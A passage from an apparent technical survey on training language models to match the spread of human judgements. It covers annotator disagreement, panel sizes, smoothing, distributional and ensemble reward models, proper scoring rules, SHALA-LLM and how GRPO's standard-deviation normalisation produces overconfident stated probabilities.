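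When an item is ambiguous, the target distribution should include the spread of judgements, at least for the item as written. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a user who told a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database program. One response described the server's virtues and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input, both fair readings of the request. One more sentence from the user would probably make the meaning clear, so a chatbot might do better to ask than to reproduce the disagreement. Ambiguity can also lead one person to judge the same item differently at different times. In a made-up example from *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026), an annotator sees the remark "Oh, that's just perfect" without context and judges it offensive on one occasion but not on another, which someone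 checking for consistency would mistake for carelessness.

Disagreements that come from differences in values or perception remain however clear the item is. Zhang and colleagues' examples include a request for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response lists some, and the other states that physical discipline is never acceptable. The proportion of annotators who prefer each response depends on who is asked, so the target has to specify a population. Part of the disagreement may still come from ambiguity, because some annotators may picture hitting and others a tug on the lead.

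Error seems to explain only a minority of disagreements about chatbot responses. Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets in which several people compared the same pair of responses. Annotators preferred different responses in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. In the researchers' manual analysis, more than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, format or an underspecified request. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyses 10,794 real comparisons on creative and everyday prompts. Users picked a winner in 79% of them, but two other annotators who examined 50 of the pairs found both responses acceptable in over 92% of those they examined.

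### Separating errors from legitimate answers

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) defines an annotation error as a label that someone assigns for an invalid reason, such as sloppiness or a misunderstood instruction. A label doesn't show why it was chosen, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues also collected reasons. Four annotators labelled 500 ChaosNLI items, with more than one label allowed per item, and wrote a sentence to justify each label. This produced 1,933 pairs of label and explanation. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the pairs without names and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, which gave 7,732 judgements. A label counts as an error if none of the annotators who chose it judged that their own explanation made sense.

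By this test, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors, about 15%. Removing them raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Keeping only the labels that at least two of the other three annotators approved raised it to 0.69 instead. The higher figure is weak evidence that the second rule finds errors better, because removing whatever other annotators reject will raise agreement even if the rejected answers were reasonable. Under the first rule, items still had 1.5 labels on average, so much of the disagreement remained.

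Chew and colleagues offer a statistical version of the same separation. They model the label that annotator $i$ gives item $j$ on occasion $t$ as

$$Y_{ijt} \sim f(\mu_j + \delta_{ij},\ \beta_j,\ \rho_i,\ \sigma_{ijt})$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the shared reading of the item, $\delta_{ij}$ is the annotator's stable departure from it, $\beta_j$ is the item's difficulty or ambiguity, $\rho_i$ is the annotator's general habits (such as strictness) and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is a momentary lapse. A target for a subjective task should keep $\delta$ and drop $\sigma$. One label per person cannot separate the two, so annotators must label or judge the same items twice.

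They applied the model to the VariErr judgements and concluded that the task is closer to many individual truths than to one shared truth, but the evidence is more mixed. Their criterion for individual truths is that differences between labellers, and between particular pairs of labeller and judge, should far exceed differences between items. The variances were 0.02 for labellers and 0.23 for pairs, both well below the 0.94 for items. The largest variance, 1.16, was for judges, which shows that some people approve explanations more readily than others. All of these figures except the one for items are rough estimates, because there were only four annotators.

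Removing errors from the training labels can move a model further from a crowd's distribution. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) trained two small language models on the VariErr labels, then compared their predictions on other items with ChaosNLI's hundred-annotator distributions. Removing the labels that people had flagged as errors raised the KL divergence from 0.170 to 0.251 for one model and from 0.167 to 0.247 for the other. This may be because the crowd's distributions contain the same kind of errors. The training targets may also have contributed, because each surviving label got an equal share. Deleting one of two labels therefore turned a 50/50 target into 100/0, and KL divergence heavily penalises a model that gives almost no probability to an answer people chose.

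Another of their results supports the second explanation. When language models wrote the explanations, three of the four models justified all three labels for practically every item, which made every target uniform. Training on these targets gave a KL divergence of 0.118, lower than training on either set of human labels, although the first small model's score for identifying labels fell from 0.58 to 0.45. A model can therefore reach a low divergence on items chosen for disagreement by spreading probability across all the labels.

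### How many annotators a target needs

Even perfectly careful annotators are a sample. If a share $p$ of a population would choose an answer and $N$ people drawn at random are asked, the standard error of the observed share is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

The standard error of the balloon picture's 60% joy share is 0.22 with 5 annotators and 0.05 with 100. Five annotators can only give shares in steps of 0.2, and in 59% of five-person panels nobody answers fear. Small panels also make people seem to agree more than they do. The true distribution of answers for the balloon picture has an entropy of 1.30 bits, but the average entropy of a five-person panel's votes is 0.97 bits.

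The noise matters less when a model learns from many items, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Kohli (2026) measured this effect in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* by training a classifier on ChaosNLI with targets from 3 to 100 annotators per item and comparing it with one trained on majority labels. KL divergence measured how closely the classifier matched people's proportions, and entropy correlation measured whether it was more uncertain on the items that divided people more. The last two columns below show what share of the 100-annotator improvement each smaller panel achieved.

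| Annotators | Standard error of a 0.6 share | Chance that nobody picks a 10% answer | KL improvement (Kohli) | Entropy correlation improvement (Kohli) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.28 | 73% | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 59% | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 0.15 | 35% | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 0.11 | 12% | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.5% | 98% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.003% | 100% | 100% |

Ten annotators are nearly enough to estimate the proportions roughly, but it takes 20 to 50 to identify the divisive items. A dataset of chatbot safety ratings showed the same pattern, with 90% of the improvement from three annotators for the proportions and 62% for identifying divisive items. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) also found little benefit beyond 20 annotators per item when estimating how polarised people are. Kohli's figures are slightly optimistic for small budgets, because he used all 100 annotators' labels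 to decide when to stop training. They also come from supervised classifiers, so they are only a guide for reinforcement learning.

With a fixed number of votes, labelling more items may be better than collecting more votes on each. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained models to state the probability that people prefer one response to another. Reinforcement learning on 50,000 comparisons with one vote each gave a mean squared error of 0.076, against 0.097 for supervised learning on 5,000 comparisons with ten votes each. The training methods also differed, so this result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from labelling more items.

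### Smoothing

A five-person panel with three votes for joy and two for awe gives fear a share of zero, and therefore a log reward of minus infinity. A common repair is to add a small pseudo-count $a$ to each of the $K$ categories:

$$\hat p_c = \frac{n_c + a}{N + aK}$$

With $a = 1/3$ and three emotions, the panel's 60/40/0 becomes 56/39/6. The log reward for fear is now −2.9, reasonably close to the −2.3 it would be at fear's true share of 10%. This amounts to adding one imaginary annotator who splits their vote evenly. It has little effect on a large panel, and with a hundred people 60/40/0 becomes 59.7/39.9/0.3. It assumes that all answers are equally plausible before anyone votes. That is doubtful with eight emotions, because a picture that people find joyful is more likely to inspire awe than disgust.

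In Kohli's experiment, pseudo-counts reduced the KL divergence with ten annotators to 0.137, almost the same as the 0.136 with a hundred. They closed only 87% of the gap in entropy correlation, and the improvement over raw counts was not significant. Pseudo-counts can smooth a noisy estimate, but they add no information about which items are contentious.

Label smoothing needs no extra annotators. It spreads a fixed share $s$ of the hard label's probability equally across all categories. With $s = 0.3$, every picture labelled joy, including the balloon and the birthday party, gets the target 80/10/10. Kohli compared smoothing with full annotator distributions on items of low, medium and high disagreement. The KL divergence with smoothing was 0.177 at all three levels, while with annotators' distributions it was 0.121, 0.121 and 0.167 respectively. Raising $s$ to 0.5 lowered the divergence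 to 0.143 on high-disagreement items but raised it to 0.265 on low-disagreement ones.

### Surveys, word norms and other models

Replacing a small panel with a survey of a thousand people reduces the standard error of a 60% share to about 1.5 percentage points, but only for the questions asked and the people surveyed. Pooling responses can also hide disagreement between groups. If 90% of people in one country agree with a statement and 10% in an equally large one do, the pooled target is 50/50, which describes neither country. GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions, therefore records shares by country. A model trained on these shares needs to be given the country along with the question.

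Lexical norms are people's average ratings of words, for instance how strongly a word suggests joy or fear. Unlike a uniform pseudo-count, they can indicate which emotions are close to each other, and one method for pictures uses a lexicon as its prior. But because norms describe words, a target that combines only a hard label with word norms is the same for every picture with that label, as it is with label smoothing.

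The cheapest way to collect votes is to generate them with another model. Li and colleagues used Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, which answered each comparison in a randomly chosen persona. The variance of the average vote falls as $1/m$ for $m$ votes, but the average converges to Gemini's proportions, which may differ from people's. The test votes also came from Gemini, so the error of 0.076 measures distance from a simulated panel.

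A model's guesses may be least reliable on items that divide people, where a distributional target is most needed. Ni and colleagues found that models trained on verifiable rewards did worse on these items than their RLHF counterparts. Adding a few human-labelled examples to the prompt does not reliably correct the guesses. On randomly chosen items, five examples brought the models' proportions closer to people's in 80% of comparisons for hate speech, but in none for preferences between chatbot answers.

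### Disagreement over pairs of responses

Open-ended requests don't give raters a fixed list of categories to choose from, so the data are usually comparisons between two responses. A reward model can represent a 60/40 split in raters' preferences by giving the two responses slightly different scores, but a single score cannot distinguish a response that everyone finds mediocre from one that half of people love and half hate.

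Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to keep more information with the Distributional Preference Reward Model, introduced in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling*. Lacking real crowd data, they simulated annotators by having a commercial language model play different personas. Each simulated annotator put a response into one of six categories, with values ranging from 1 for "helpful and harmless" to −3 for "not helpful and harmful". The reward model predicted the share of annotators in each category. Its training loss was the optimal-transport distance, which is the least movement of probability needed to turn the predicted distribution into the real one, with each move weighted by the difference between the two categories' values. The loss is therefore larger when the model mistakes a mildly helpful response for a harmful one than when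 it mistakes it for an unhelpful one. But "not helpful, harmless" and "helpful, harmful" both have a value of −1, so confusing these two adds nothing to the loss.

The reinforcement learning used only the distribution's expected value, as an ordinary reward. A response that 60% of people find helpful and harmless and 40% find unhelpful and harmful therefore gets the same reward, −0.6, as a harmless response that 20% find helpful.

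Zhang and colleagues gave each response a mean reward and a variance. The difference between two responses' rewards, A's minus B's, then has a normal distribution. The predicted share of people who prefer A is the probability that this difference is above 0.5, the share who prefer B is the probability that it is below −0.5, and the rest call it a tie. If the mean difference is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1, 50% of people prefer A, 34% call it a tie and 16% prefer B. If the standard deviation is 3, 50% still prefer A, but 37% prefer B.

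On one dataset, this model picked the response that annotators preferred as often as a standard reward model did (66% of the time). It was better at detecting divisive pairs, scoring 0.62 against 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. This modest ability is useful for setting such pairs aside during training, but it doesn't determine what the policy should do with them.

### Pairwise calibrated rewards

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, represent the disagreement with several reward functions that vote. Function $r_j$ has weight $\alpha_j$, and the weights sum to 1. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the share of the vote for $y_1$ is

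$$\hat p(x, y_1, y_2) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j \, \mathbf{1}[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. If $p^*$ is the share of people who prefer $y_1$, the ensemble is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated when the average of $(\hat p - p^*)^2$ over prompts and pairs is at most $\varepsilon$. Five equally weighted functions match a 60/40 split exactly if three of them prefer the first response.

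An ensemble that copied every annotator would be perfectly calibrated but impractically large. Halpern and colleagues prove that a number of functions proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ is enough. If we draw $k$ people at random and use each one's preferences as a reward function, the sampling formula from earlier gives an expected squared error on a pair of $p^*(1-p^*)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. With 25 people the expected error is at most 0.01, and at least one possible panel does at least that well. The size does not depend on the number of annotators or prompts. The theorem shows that a small ensemble exists, but finding one can be difficult. Even for a single prompt with all the shares known, finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP.

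Halpern and colleagues trained reward models one at a time, each on the error left by the previous ones, and readjusted the weights after each addition. They built ensembles of up to eight Llama-3-8B reward models on each of four datasets, three with human votes and one with model-based scores. Ensembles of two to four models often had a lower error on new prompts than any single yes-or-no voter could achieve, and the gains tapered off at around six models. This comparison slightly favours the ensemble, because a single function that must vote all or nothing has a squared error of at least 0.16 on a 60/40 pair, while a standard reward model whose score difference is converted into a probability can also give 0.6. The ensemble adds several coherent viewpoints, each of which could be used to train its own policy. Halpern and colleagues did not train those policies, but they used the reward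 models to rank 100 sampled responses to each of 50 prompts and found that the rankings differed within each ensemble.

Votes on pairs of responses do not determine how many people like each response best. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50/50, and B is nobody's favourite. If instead all six orders are equally common, every pair still splits 50/50, but B is the favourite of a third of people. An ensemble that learns only from pairs cannot distinguish these populations.

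A calibrated ensemble can also contain an outlier, a member whose preferences most people would strongly reject, as long as the other members balance it. Halpern and colleagues define a member's disagreement rate as how often it disagrees with a random annotator on a random pair. For a chosen $\beta \geq 2$, they call a member an outlier if this rate exceeds $\beta$ times the lowest rate any single function could achieve, plus $(\beta+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. They prove that outliers make up at most $1/(\beta-1)$ of the ensemble's weight, and that removing them leaves an error of at most $(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + 1/(\beta-1))^2$.

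This guarantee is weak where people disagree most. In MultiPref, one of the four datasets, an average of 63% of annotators side with the majority on each pair, so even the best single function disagrees with annotators at least 37% of the time. With $\beta = 3$, the threshold is above 100%, so no member can count as an outlier. With any smaller $\beta$, the theorem allows outliers to hold more than half of the weight.

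### Should a model reproduce human spread at all?

When a question is about people, such as how museum visitors will react to the balloon picture, 60/30/10 is the right answer and "joy" is an incomplete one. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, whose last word is German for "end in itself", argues more broadly that real variation cannot and should not be eliminated, and that treating all disagreement as error flattens the plurality of human values. The effect accumulates over many items. If the same 40% of people are outvoted on each of a thousand items, a model trained on the majority answers gives their answer on none of them.

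Predicting disagreement is also useful in practice. Language models often judge other models, and a judge that can predict when people will be divided can declare a tie or refer the matter to a person. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 74% of the pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73% of those on which they agreed.

One objection to matching the distribution of human judgements is that it includes prejudice. Suppose 30% of annotators call a friendly remark offensive because of the dialect it is written in. A model that matches them perfectly will also call it offensive 30% of the time. Tests for careless errors do not help, because these annotators may well stand by their labels a month later. Removing outliers does not help either, because it can discard a harmless minority taste and keep a prejudice that most people share. Someone has to judge which views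 the target should exclude, on grounds other than how common they are. For highly contested topics, Halpern and colleagues themselves think that a neutral answer, or even a refusal, is often safer than calibration.

Another objection is that the annotators may be the wrong population. The VariErr annotators were the paper's first author and master's students in computational linguistics, while ChaosNLI used crowdworkers. Neither group was chosen to represent the people who will use a model. More votes from the same group make the estimate more precise but not more representative. Reweighting can help if the group includes enough people of each relevant kind, but it cannot add views that nobody in the group holds.

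The remaining objection is that sampling in proportion can mislead an individual user. A model that names each emotion as often as people do is well calibrated over a thousand requests, but someone who asks once about the balloon has a 10% chance of being told "fear", with no hint that most people would disagree. If they ask again, they may get a different answer, which makes the model look unreliable. Halpern and colleagues suggest sampling in proportion mainly for creative work and recommendations, where variety over many requests is valuable in itself.

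A stated distribution avoids this problem because the user sees "joy 60%, awe 30%, fear 10%" in a single response. An answer set also avoids it but omits the proportions. The goal of covering the range of reasonable views in such a set is called Overton pluralism. Neither format removes a prejudice or corrects an unrepresentative panel, although a response with a stated distribution can at least include whose opinions the numbers describe.

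## Rewarding the probabilities a model states

Stated distributions are the easiest kind to reward, because a program can score each response separately. The model gives a probability for every category in a format fixed by the prompt, a parser extracts the numbers, and a formula compares them with the annotators' labels. Whether the model learns the annotators' proportions depends on the formula, which labels it uses, and a detail of how GRPO computes advantages.

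### Why one fresh label is enough

A proper scoring rule is a score for stated probabilities whose expected value is best when the model states the true ones. The best-known example is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. If the model states $q$ and one annotator's label is $y$, the loss is

$$B(q, y) = \sum_c (q_c - \mathbf{1}[y = c])^2$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y=c]$ is 1 for the chosen category and 0 for the others. The reward is the loss with its sign reversed.

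Suppose training draws a new annotator's label each time the balloon picture comes up. The indicator for category $c$ is then 1 with probability $p_c$, and the expected loss is

$$E[B] = \sum_c (q_c^2 - 2 q_c p_c + p_c) = \sum_c (q_c - p_c)^2 + 1 - \sum_c p_c^2$$

The model controls only the first sum on the right, which is zero when $q$ equals $p$ and positive otherwise. The rest is the unavoidable loss from people's disagreement, which for the balloon is $1 - 0.46 = 0.54$. Here are the losses for four statements:

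| Stated (joy/awe/fear) | Loss if the label is joy | Awe | Fear | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/30/10 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 1.26 | 0.54 |
| 60/10/30 | 0.26 | 1.26 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| 33/33/33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 100/0/0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 |

The program doesn't need the 60/30/10 split. It uses one vote at a time, and the true proportions still give the lowest average loss. A dataset may hold only one vote per picture, but a model trained on many similar pictures can learn how often people call them joyful. Training repeatedly on the same single votes is riskier, because the model can memorise them.

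As before, training pushes the policy towards the one response with the highest expected reward, but that response is now the text "joy 60%, awe 30%, fear 10%". In *Judging with Confidence*, Li and colleagues prove this for yes-or-no questions. The average squared error of a stated probability that varies is the square of its average error plus its variance, so a model that sometimes states 50% and sometimes 70% does worse than one that always states 60%. Rewarding stated probabilities does not determine which emotion the model names when asked for just one, since stated and sampled distributions can differ widely.

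The logarithmic score rewards a rollout with $\log q_y$. It is also proper, for the same reason that it works in supervised learning. For the balloon, its highest achievable expected value is −0.90. Implementations set a minimum for stated probabilities to avoid infinite penalties.

A single label gives a noisy signal. On the 60% of visits when the label is joy, stating certainty in joy has a lower loss than the honest statement of 60/30/10. The honest statement still has the lower average loss because the difference is larger on the other visits, where its loss is lower by 1.14 when the label is awe and by 0.74 when it is fear.

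If a dataset has several votes per item, averaging the loss over them removes some of the noise without changing the loss's expected value. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured such noise in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, where they trained a model to recommend films. Each request had replies from several people, and the usual method scored the model's lists against one reply at a time. The choice of reply accounted for 85% of the variance of the advantages. When they averaged the advantages over all replies, the share of people's suggestions that the model found rose by 0.93 percentage points.

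### Labels and distances that break the property

Under a proper scoring rule, the model learns the distribution of whatever labels the program supplies. If the label for the balloon is always the majority's "joy", stating "joy" with certainty has a loss of 0, while stating the actual 60/30/10 split has a loss of 0.26. Majority votes from small panels distort the stated probabilities almost as much. If the program scores the model against the majority of a new five-person panel each time, and skips panels without a majority, the best statement is about 80/19/1, because that is how often each emotion wins. The program should therefore use individual votes as labels.

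A model's stated probabilities $q$ can also be scored against the proportions $\hat p$ in a panel's votes, as long as the formula is a squared difference. For any panel size, the average of $\sum_c(q_c - \hat p_c)^2$ over random panels is lowest when $q$ matches the true proportions.

The Jensen-Shannon distance lacks this property. If the panel is a single person, stating 60/30/10 for the balloon gives an expected distance of 0.59, while stating certainty in joy gives 0.40. With five people, the distortion is smaller. The honest 60/30/10 has an expected distance of 0.287 from the panel's votes, while 70/30/0, which rules out fear, has 0.282. Most five-person panels contain no vote for fear, and the model gains more on those than it loses on the others. With a hundred votes, the observed proportions are close to the true ones, so the problem nearly disappears.

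### SHALA-LLM

Wu and colleagues built SHALA-LLM on this distance. The model states a probability for every category, and its reward is

$$r = \tilde H(p)\,\left[1 - D_{JS}(q, p)\right]$$

where $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the stated distribution $q$ and the annotator distribution $p$. The weight $\tilde H(p)$ is the entropy of the annotator distribution divided by its maximum, so that it runs from 0 when everyone agrees to 1 when people split evenly. It is meant to make the model learn more from contested items. For the balloon the weight is 0.82, so an exact match earns 0.82 and certainty in joy earns 0.42. For the birthday party, which 98% of people call joy, the weight is 0.10 and no statement can earn more than that.

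The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model from Alibaba that accepts speech as well as text, with four rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. They used three datasets:

- the SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI (3,113 items)
- MSP-Podcast, from which they kept 12,955 short clips of podcast speech labelled with eight emotions by at least five people each
- GoEmotions, from which they kept 6,567 Reddit comments with at least three usable sets of labels each, and merged its 27 emotions into six plus "neutral"

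One comparison model was trained from the same starting point with a majority-label reward, equal to the probability it stated for the most common label. That reward is linear in the stated probabilities, so the model maximises its expected reward by putting all its probability on the label most likely to be the majority. Another used SHALA's reward with the entropy weight fixed at 1. The F1 scores below are also for the majority label and weight all categories equally.

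| Dataset | Measure | Untrained | Majority-label reward | SHALA without weight | SHALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | JS distance | 0.375 | 0.477 | 0.192 | 0.181 |
| ChaosNLI | F1 | 0.473 | 0.650 | 0.686 | 0.758 |
| MSP-Podcast | JS distance | 0.640 | 0.580 | 0.550 | 0.544 |
| MSP-Podcast | F1 | 0.266 | 0.233 | 0.276 | 0.301 |
| GoEmotions | JS distance | 0.681 | 0.542 | 0.449 | 0.465 |
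| GoEmotions | F1 | 0.345 | 0.591 | 0.544 | 0.589 |

On ChaosNLI, as the theory predicts, the majority-label reward made the model better at finding the majority label but worse at stating the proportions. The stated proportions worsened mainly on contested items. On a measure of overlap where 1 means identical distributions, the majority-label model scored 0.97 on items with low disagreement but 0.69 on those with high disagreement, below the untrained model's 0.84.

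The abstract reports a 62.1% cut in Jensen-Shannon distance. That figure compares SHALA with the majority-label model, whose distance had increased during training. Compared with the untrained model, the cut is 52%, which is still large. On MSP-Podcast, the corresponding cuts are only 6% and 15%, and the resulting distance of 0.544 indicates a poor match.

On ChaosNLI and MSP-Podcast, SHALA also identified the majority label better than the model trained with a majority-label reward, and on GoEmotions it did about equally well. Much of the ChaosNLI gain came from contradiction, the rarest category, where F1 was 0.09 before training, 0.50 with the majority-label reward and 0.83 with SHALA. A reward that gives partial credit may be easier to learn from than one that mostly pushes towards the common labels, though the experiment doesn't isolate the reason.

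The comparison has no Qwen model trained on the same distributions by ordinary supervised learning, so it cannot show whether reinforcement learning was needed. Published results suggest that it was not essential. On the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, an older and much smaller kind of supervised model reached a distance of 0.181, against SHALA's 0.191 (lower is better). On the MNLI part, SHALA did better, with 0.173 against 0.197. The training data differed, so neither gap is strong evidence about the methods themselves. A benchmark figure of 0.285 for MSP-Podcast may be a Jensen-Shannon divergence, which would correspond to a distance of 0.53, about level with SHALA's 0.544. If it is already a distance, it is much better than SHALA's.

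Wu and colleagues give the example of a statement about economists tired of clever analyses, which 45% of people labelled entailment, 17% neutral and 38% contradiction. The untrained model assigned all its probability to contradiction, a total variation distance of 0.62 from the human labels. SHALA stated 20% entailment, 50% neutral and 30% contradiction, which reduced the distance to 0.33. These probabilities reflected the disagreement among people, but the highest went to neutral, the label people chose least.

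### Does the entropy weight do anything?

The weight depends only on the annotators, so all rollouts for an item share it. Multiplying every reward in a group by $w$ also multiplies the group's mean and standard deviation by $w$, and GRPO's advantage becomes

$$A_i = \frac{w r_i - w\,\text{mean}(r)}{w\,\text{std}(r) + \varepsilon} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \varepsilon/w}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the small constant that prevents division by zero. Apart from that constant, the weight cancels. Suppose four rollouts have unweighted rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether the picture is the balloon with a weight of 0.82 or the birthday party with a weight of 0.10.

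This depends on SHALA dividing by the group's standard deviation, and the paper indicates that it does. The main text and the appendix on GRPO both include this division in the formula. In the appendix on training, the researchers say they used the default settings of TRL, an open-source training library, unless they specified otherwise. TRL divides by the group's standard deviation by default, according to its documentation page, Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*.

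The weight can still have an effect in two situations. First, when the rollouts state almost the same probabilities, their standard deviation can be small enough for $\varepsilon/w$ to matter. If the unweighted standard deviation is 0.001 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, the advantages shrink by 11% for the balloon and by half for the birthday party. Second, when the annotators are unanimous, the weight is zero, so every rollout gets zero reward and zero advantage. The model then learns nothing from those items, even if it states 10% for an emotion that everybody chose.

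Unanimous items make up 23% of the MSP-Podcast data and 22% of the GoEmotions data. On these datasets, the weight acts largely as a filter that removes the unanimous items, which are the ones that could teach the model when to be certain. On GoEmotions, the model trained with the weight had a higher F1 than the one trained without it, but ended slightly further from the annotators (0.465 against 0.449).

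The reported gain on ChaosNLI is harder to explain. The weight lowered the distance from 0.192 to 0.181 and raised accuracy from 73.6% to 76.8%, although few of the items are close to unanimous. The gain may be due to chance, since each figure comes from a single training run and the difference in accuracy amounts to about 20 of roughly 620 test items. F1 rose more, from 0.686 to 0.758, but it counts the small contradiction category as much as the others, so a few dozen items can change it a lot. The code may also differ from the formula. TRL can also divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which would preserve the weight's effect. Repeated runs with different random seeds would help to distinguish these explanations.

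The evidence for rewarding the distribution is therefore much stronger than the evidence for weighting by entropy. Replacing the majority-label reward with the unweighted distance accounts for 0.285 of the 0.296 reduction on ChaosNLI. Someone who wants contested items to count for more can drop the division or multiply the advantages by the weight after dividing. A minimum weight would keep the unanimous items in training.

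### How GRPO's normalisation produces overconfidence

Dividing by the standard deviation does more harm when each visit to an item draws a fresh label. In a group of two rollouts for the balloon, one might state 60/30/10 and the other 100% joy. Without the division, the 60/30/10 rollout scores higher on average, because it scores slightly lower when the label is joy and much higher when it isn't. The division removes these differences in size. With two rollouts, the better one always gets +1 and the worse one −1, so the 100% rollout gets +1 on the 60% of visits where the label is joy and −1 on the other 40%, an average of +0.2. Training then favours certainty, even though the reward is a proper scoring rule.

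Larger groups behave in much the same way. Consider a yes-or-no question to which a share $p$ of people say yes, and a policy whose rollouts all state probabilities near $m$, with a small standard deviation $s$. Under the Brier loss $(m-y)^2$, raising the stated probability slightly improves the reward at a rate of $2(1-m)$ if the label is yes and worsens it at a rate of $2m$ if the label is no. The average is

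$$2p(1-m) - 2(1-p)m = 2(p - m)$$

so training stops at $m = p$, as it should. The standard deviation of the rewards is about $2(1-m)s$ in a yes group and $2ms$ in a no group. Dividing each part by its own standard deviation gives

$$\frac{p}{s} - \frac{1-p}{s} = \frac{2p - 1}{s}$$

The expression does not depend on the stated probability $m$. If more than half of people say yes, training pushes $m$ up from any current value until it reaches 1. The logarithmic score leads to the same expression.

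Bereket and Leskovec (2025) demonstrated the effect in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They first simulated 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes" answers, and trained a minimal model that picks a probability from 1% to 99%. With GRPO and a logarithmic reward, the model learned to state 99% for every category with a rate above one half and 1% for every category below. Its expected calibration error (the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

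They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on data from real biology experiments. The model predicted whether reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in others. Its calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. PPO, an older method that uses a critic, gave 0.038, and a leave-one-out method that compares each rollout with the average of the others gave 0.040. All four models were right on 67% or 68% of the yes-or-no predictions, so someone checking only accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

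The remedy is to subtract the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. The expected advantage is then the true one multiplied by $(G-1)/G$, which changes the size of the updates but not their direction. TRL has a single setting for this. Hugging Face warns that the size of the updates then depends on the scale of the reward, so the learning rate may need adjusting.

SHALA largely avoids this bias, even though it divides each group's rewards by a positive number, because it scores every rollout against all of an item's votes at once. The target therefore stays the same between visits, and the division does not change which statement is best for that item. Some bias could remain on the emotion datasets, where similar items have different small panels.

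### Which scoring rule to use

All proper scoring rules have the same optimum, but they differ in how strongly they penalise different mistakes. When an event happens, a forecast of 5% scores worse than one of 10% by 0.69 under the logarithmic score and 0.09 under the Brier score. A forecast of 50% scores worse than one of 55% by 0.10 and 0.05 respectively. The extra penalty for a forecast five points lower is therefore about seven times as large at the low end as in the middle under the logarithmic score, but only about twice as large under the Brier score. These differences could affect what a model learns if training stops before reaching the optimum.

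Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested this on predictions of news events. Each event either happened or did not, so each question has a single label, like an item with one vote. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions with five rewards, keeping the number of steps, the data and the other settings the same. They left out both the division by the standard deviation and the KL penalty to preserve the incentive to state true probabilities.

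Besides the Brier and logarithmic scores, they used the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by $\sqrt{q^2 + (1-q)^2}$, and two scores from the beta family, which let the designer choose where on the probability scale mistakes count most. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) emphasises those near one half. These are the results on 965 new questions:

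| Training reward | Brier loss | Logarithmic score (higher is better) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 |

Every reward reduced calibration error, and the first four rules gave similar results. Beta(8,8) did worst, with an error only slightly below the untrained model's. It barely distinguishes between probabilities near 0, or between those near 1, so it would be a poor choice for teaching a model that 10% of people see fear in the balloon and 1% see it in the birthday party.

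Models with similar scores reached them in different ways. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide the improvement in Brier loss into less systematic bias, more use of relevant information, and less random noise. The model trained with the Brier score gained most from information, and the one trained with the logarithmic score had the least noise. When they repeated these two conditions with three random seeds, this contrast persisted, but the small differences in overall performance depended on the seed. They ran each of the other rewards only once. Average response length also varied sevenfold between conditions, so the conditions did not use equal amounts of computation.

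### Calibrating automated judges

An automated judge normally gives a single verdict on which of two responses is better. Li and colleagues instead trained judges to state the share of a population that would prefer the second response, using one simulated vote per comparison. The reward was either $1 - (q - y)^2$, where $q$ is the stated share and $y$ is the vote, or the logarithmic score. Outputs with no readable probability got the lowest possible reward, which taught the models to keep to the format.

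The table shows the mean squared error between the stated shares and the shares in ten simulated votes per comparison. Temperature scaling, the strongest of the simple corrections tested, adjusts the model's internal probabilities with a single number fitted to labelled examples.

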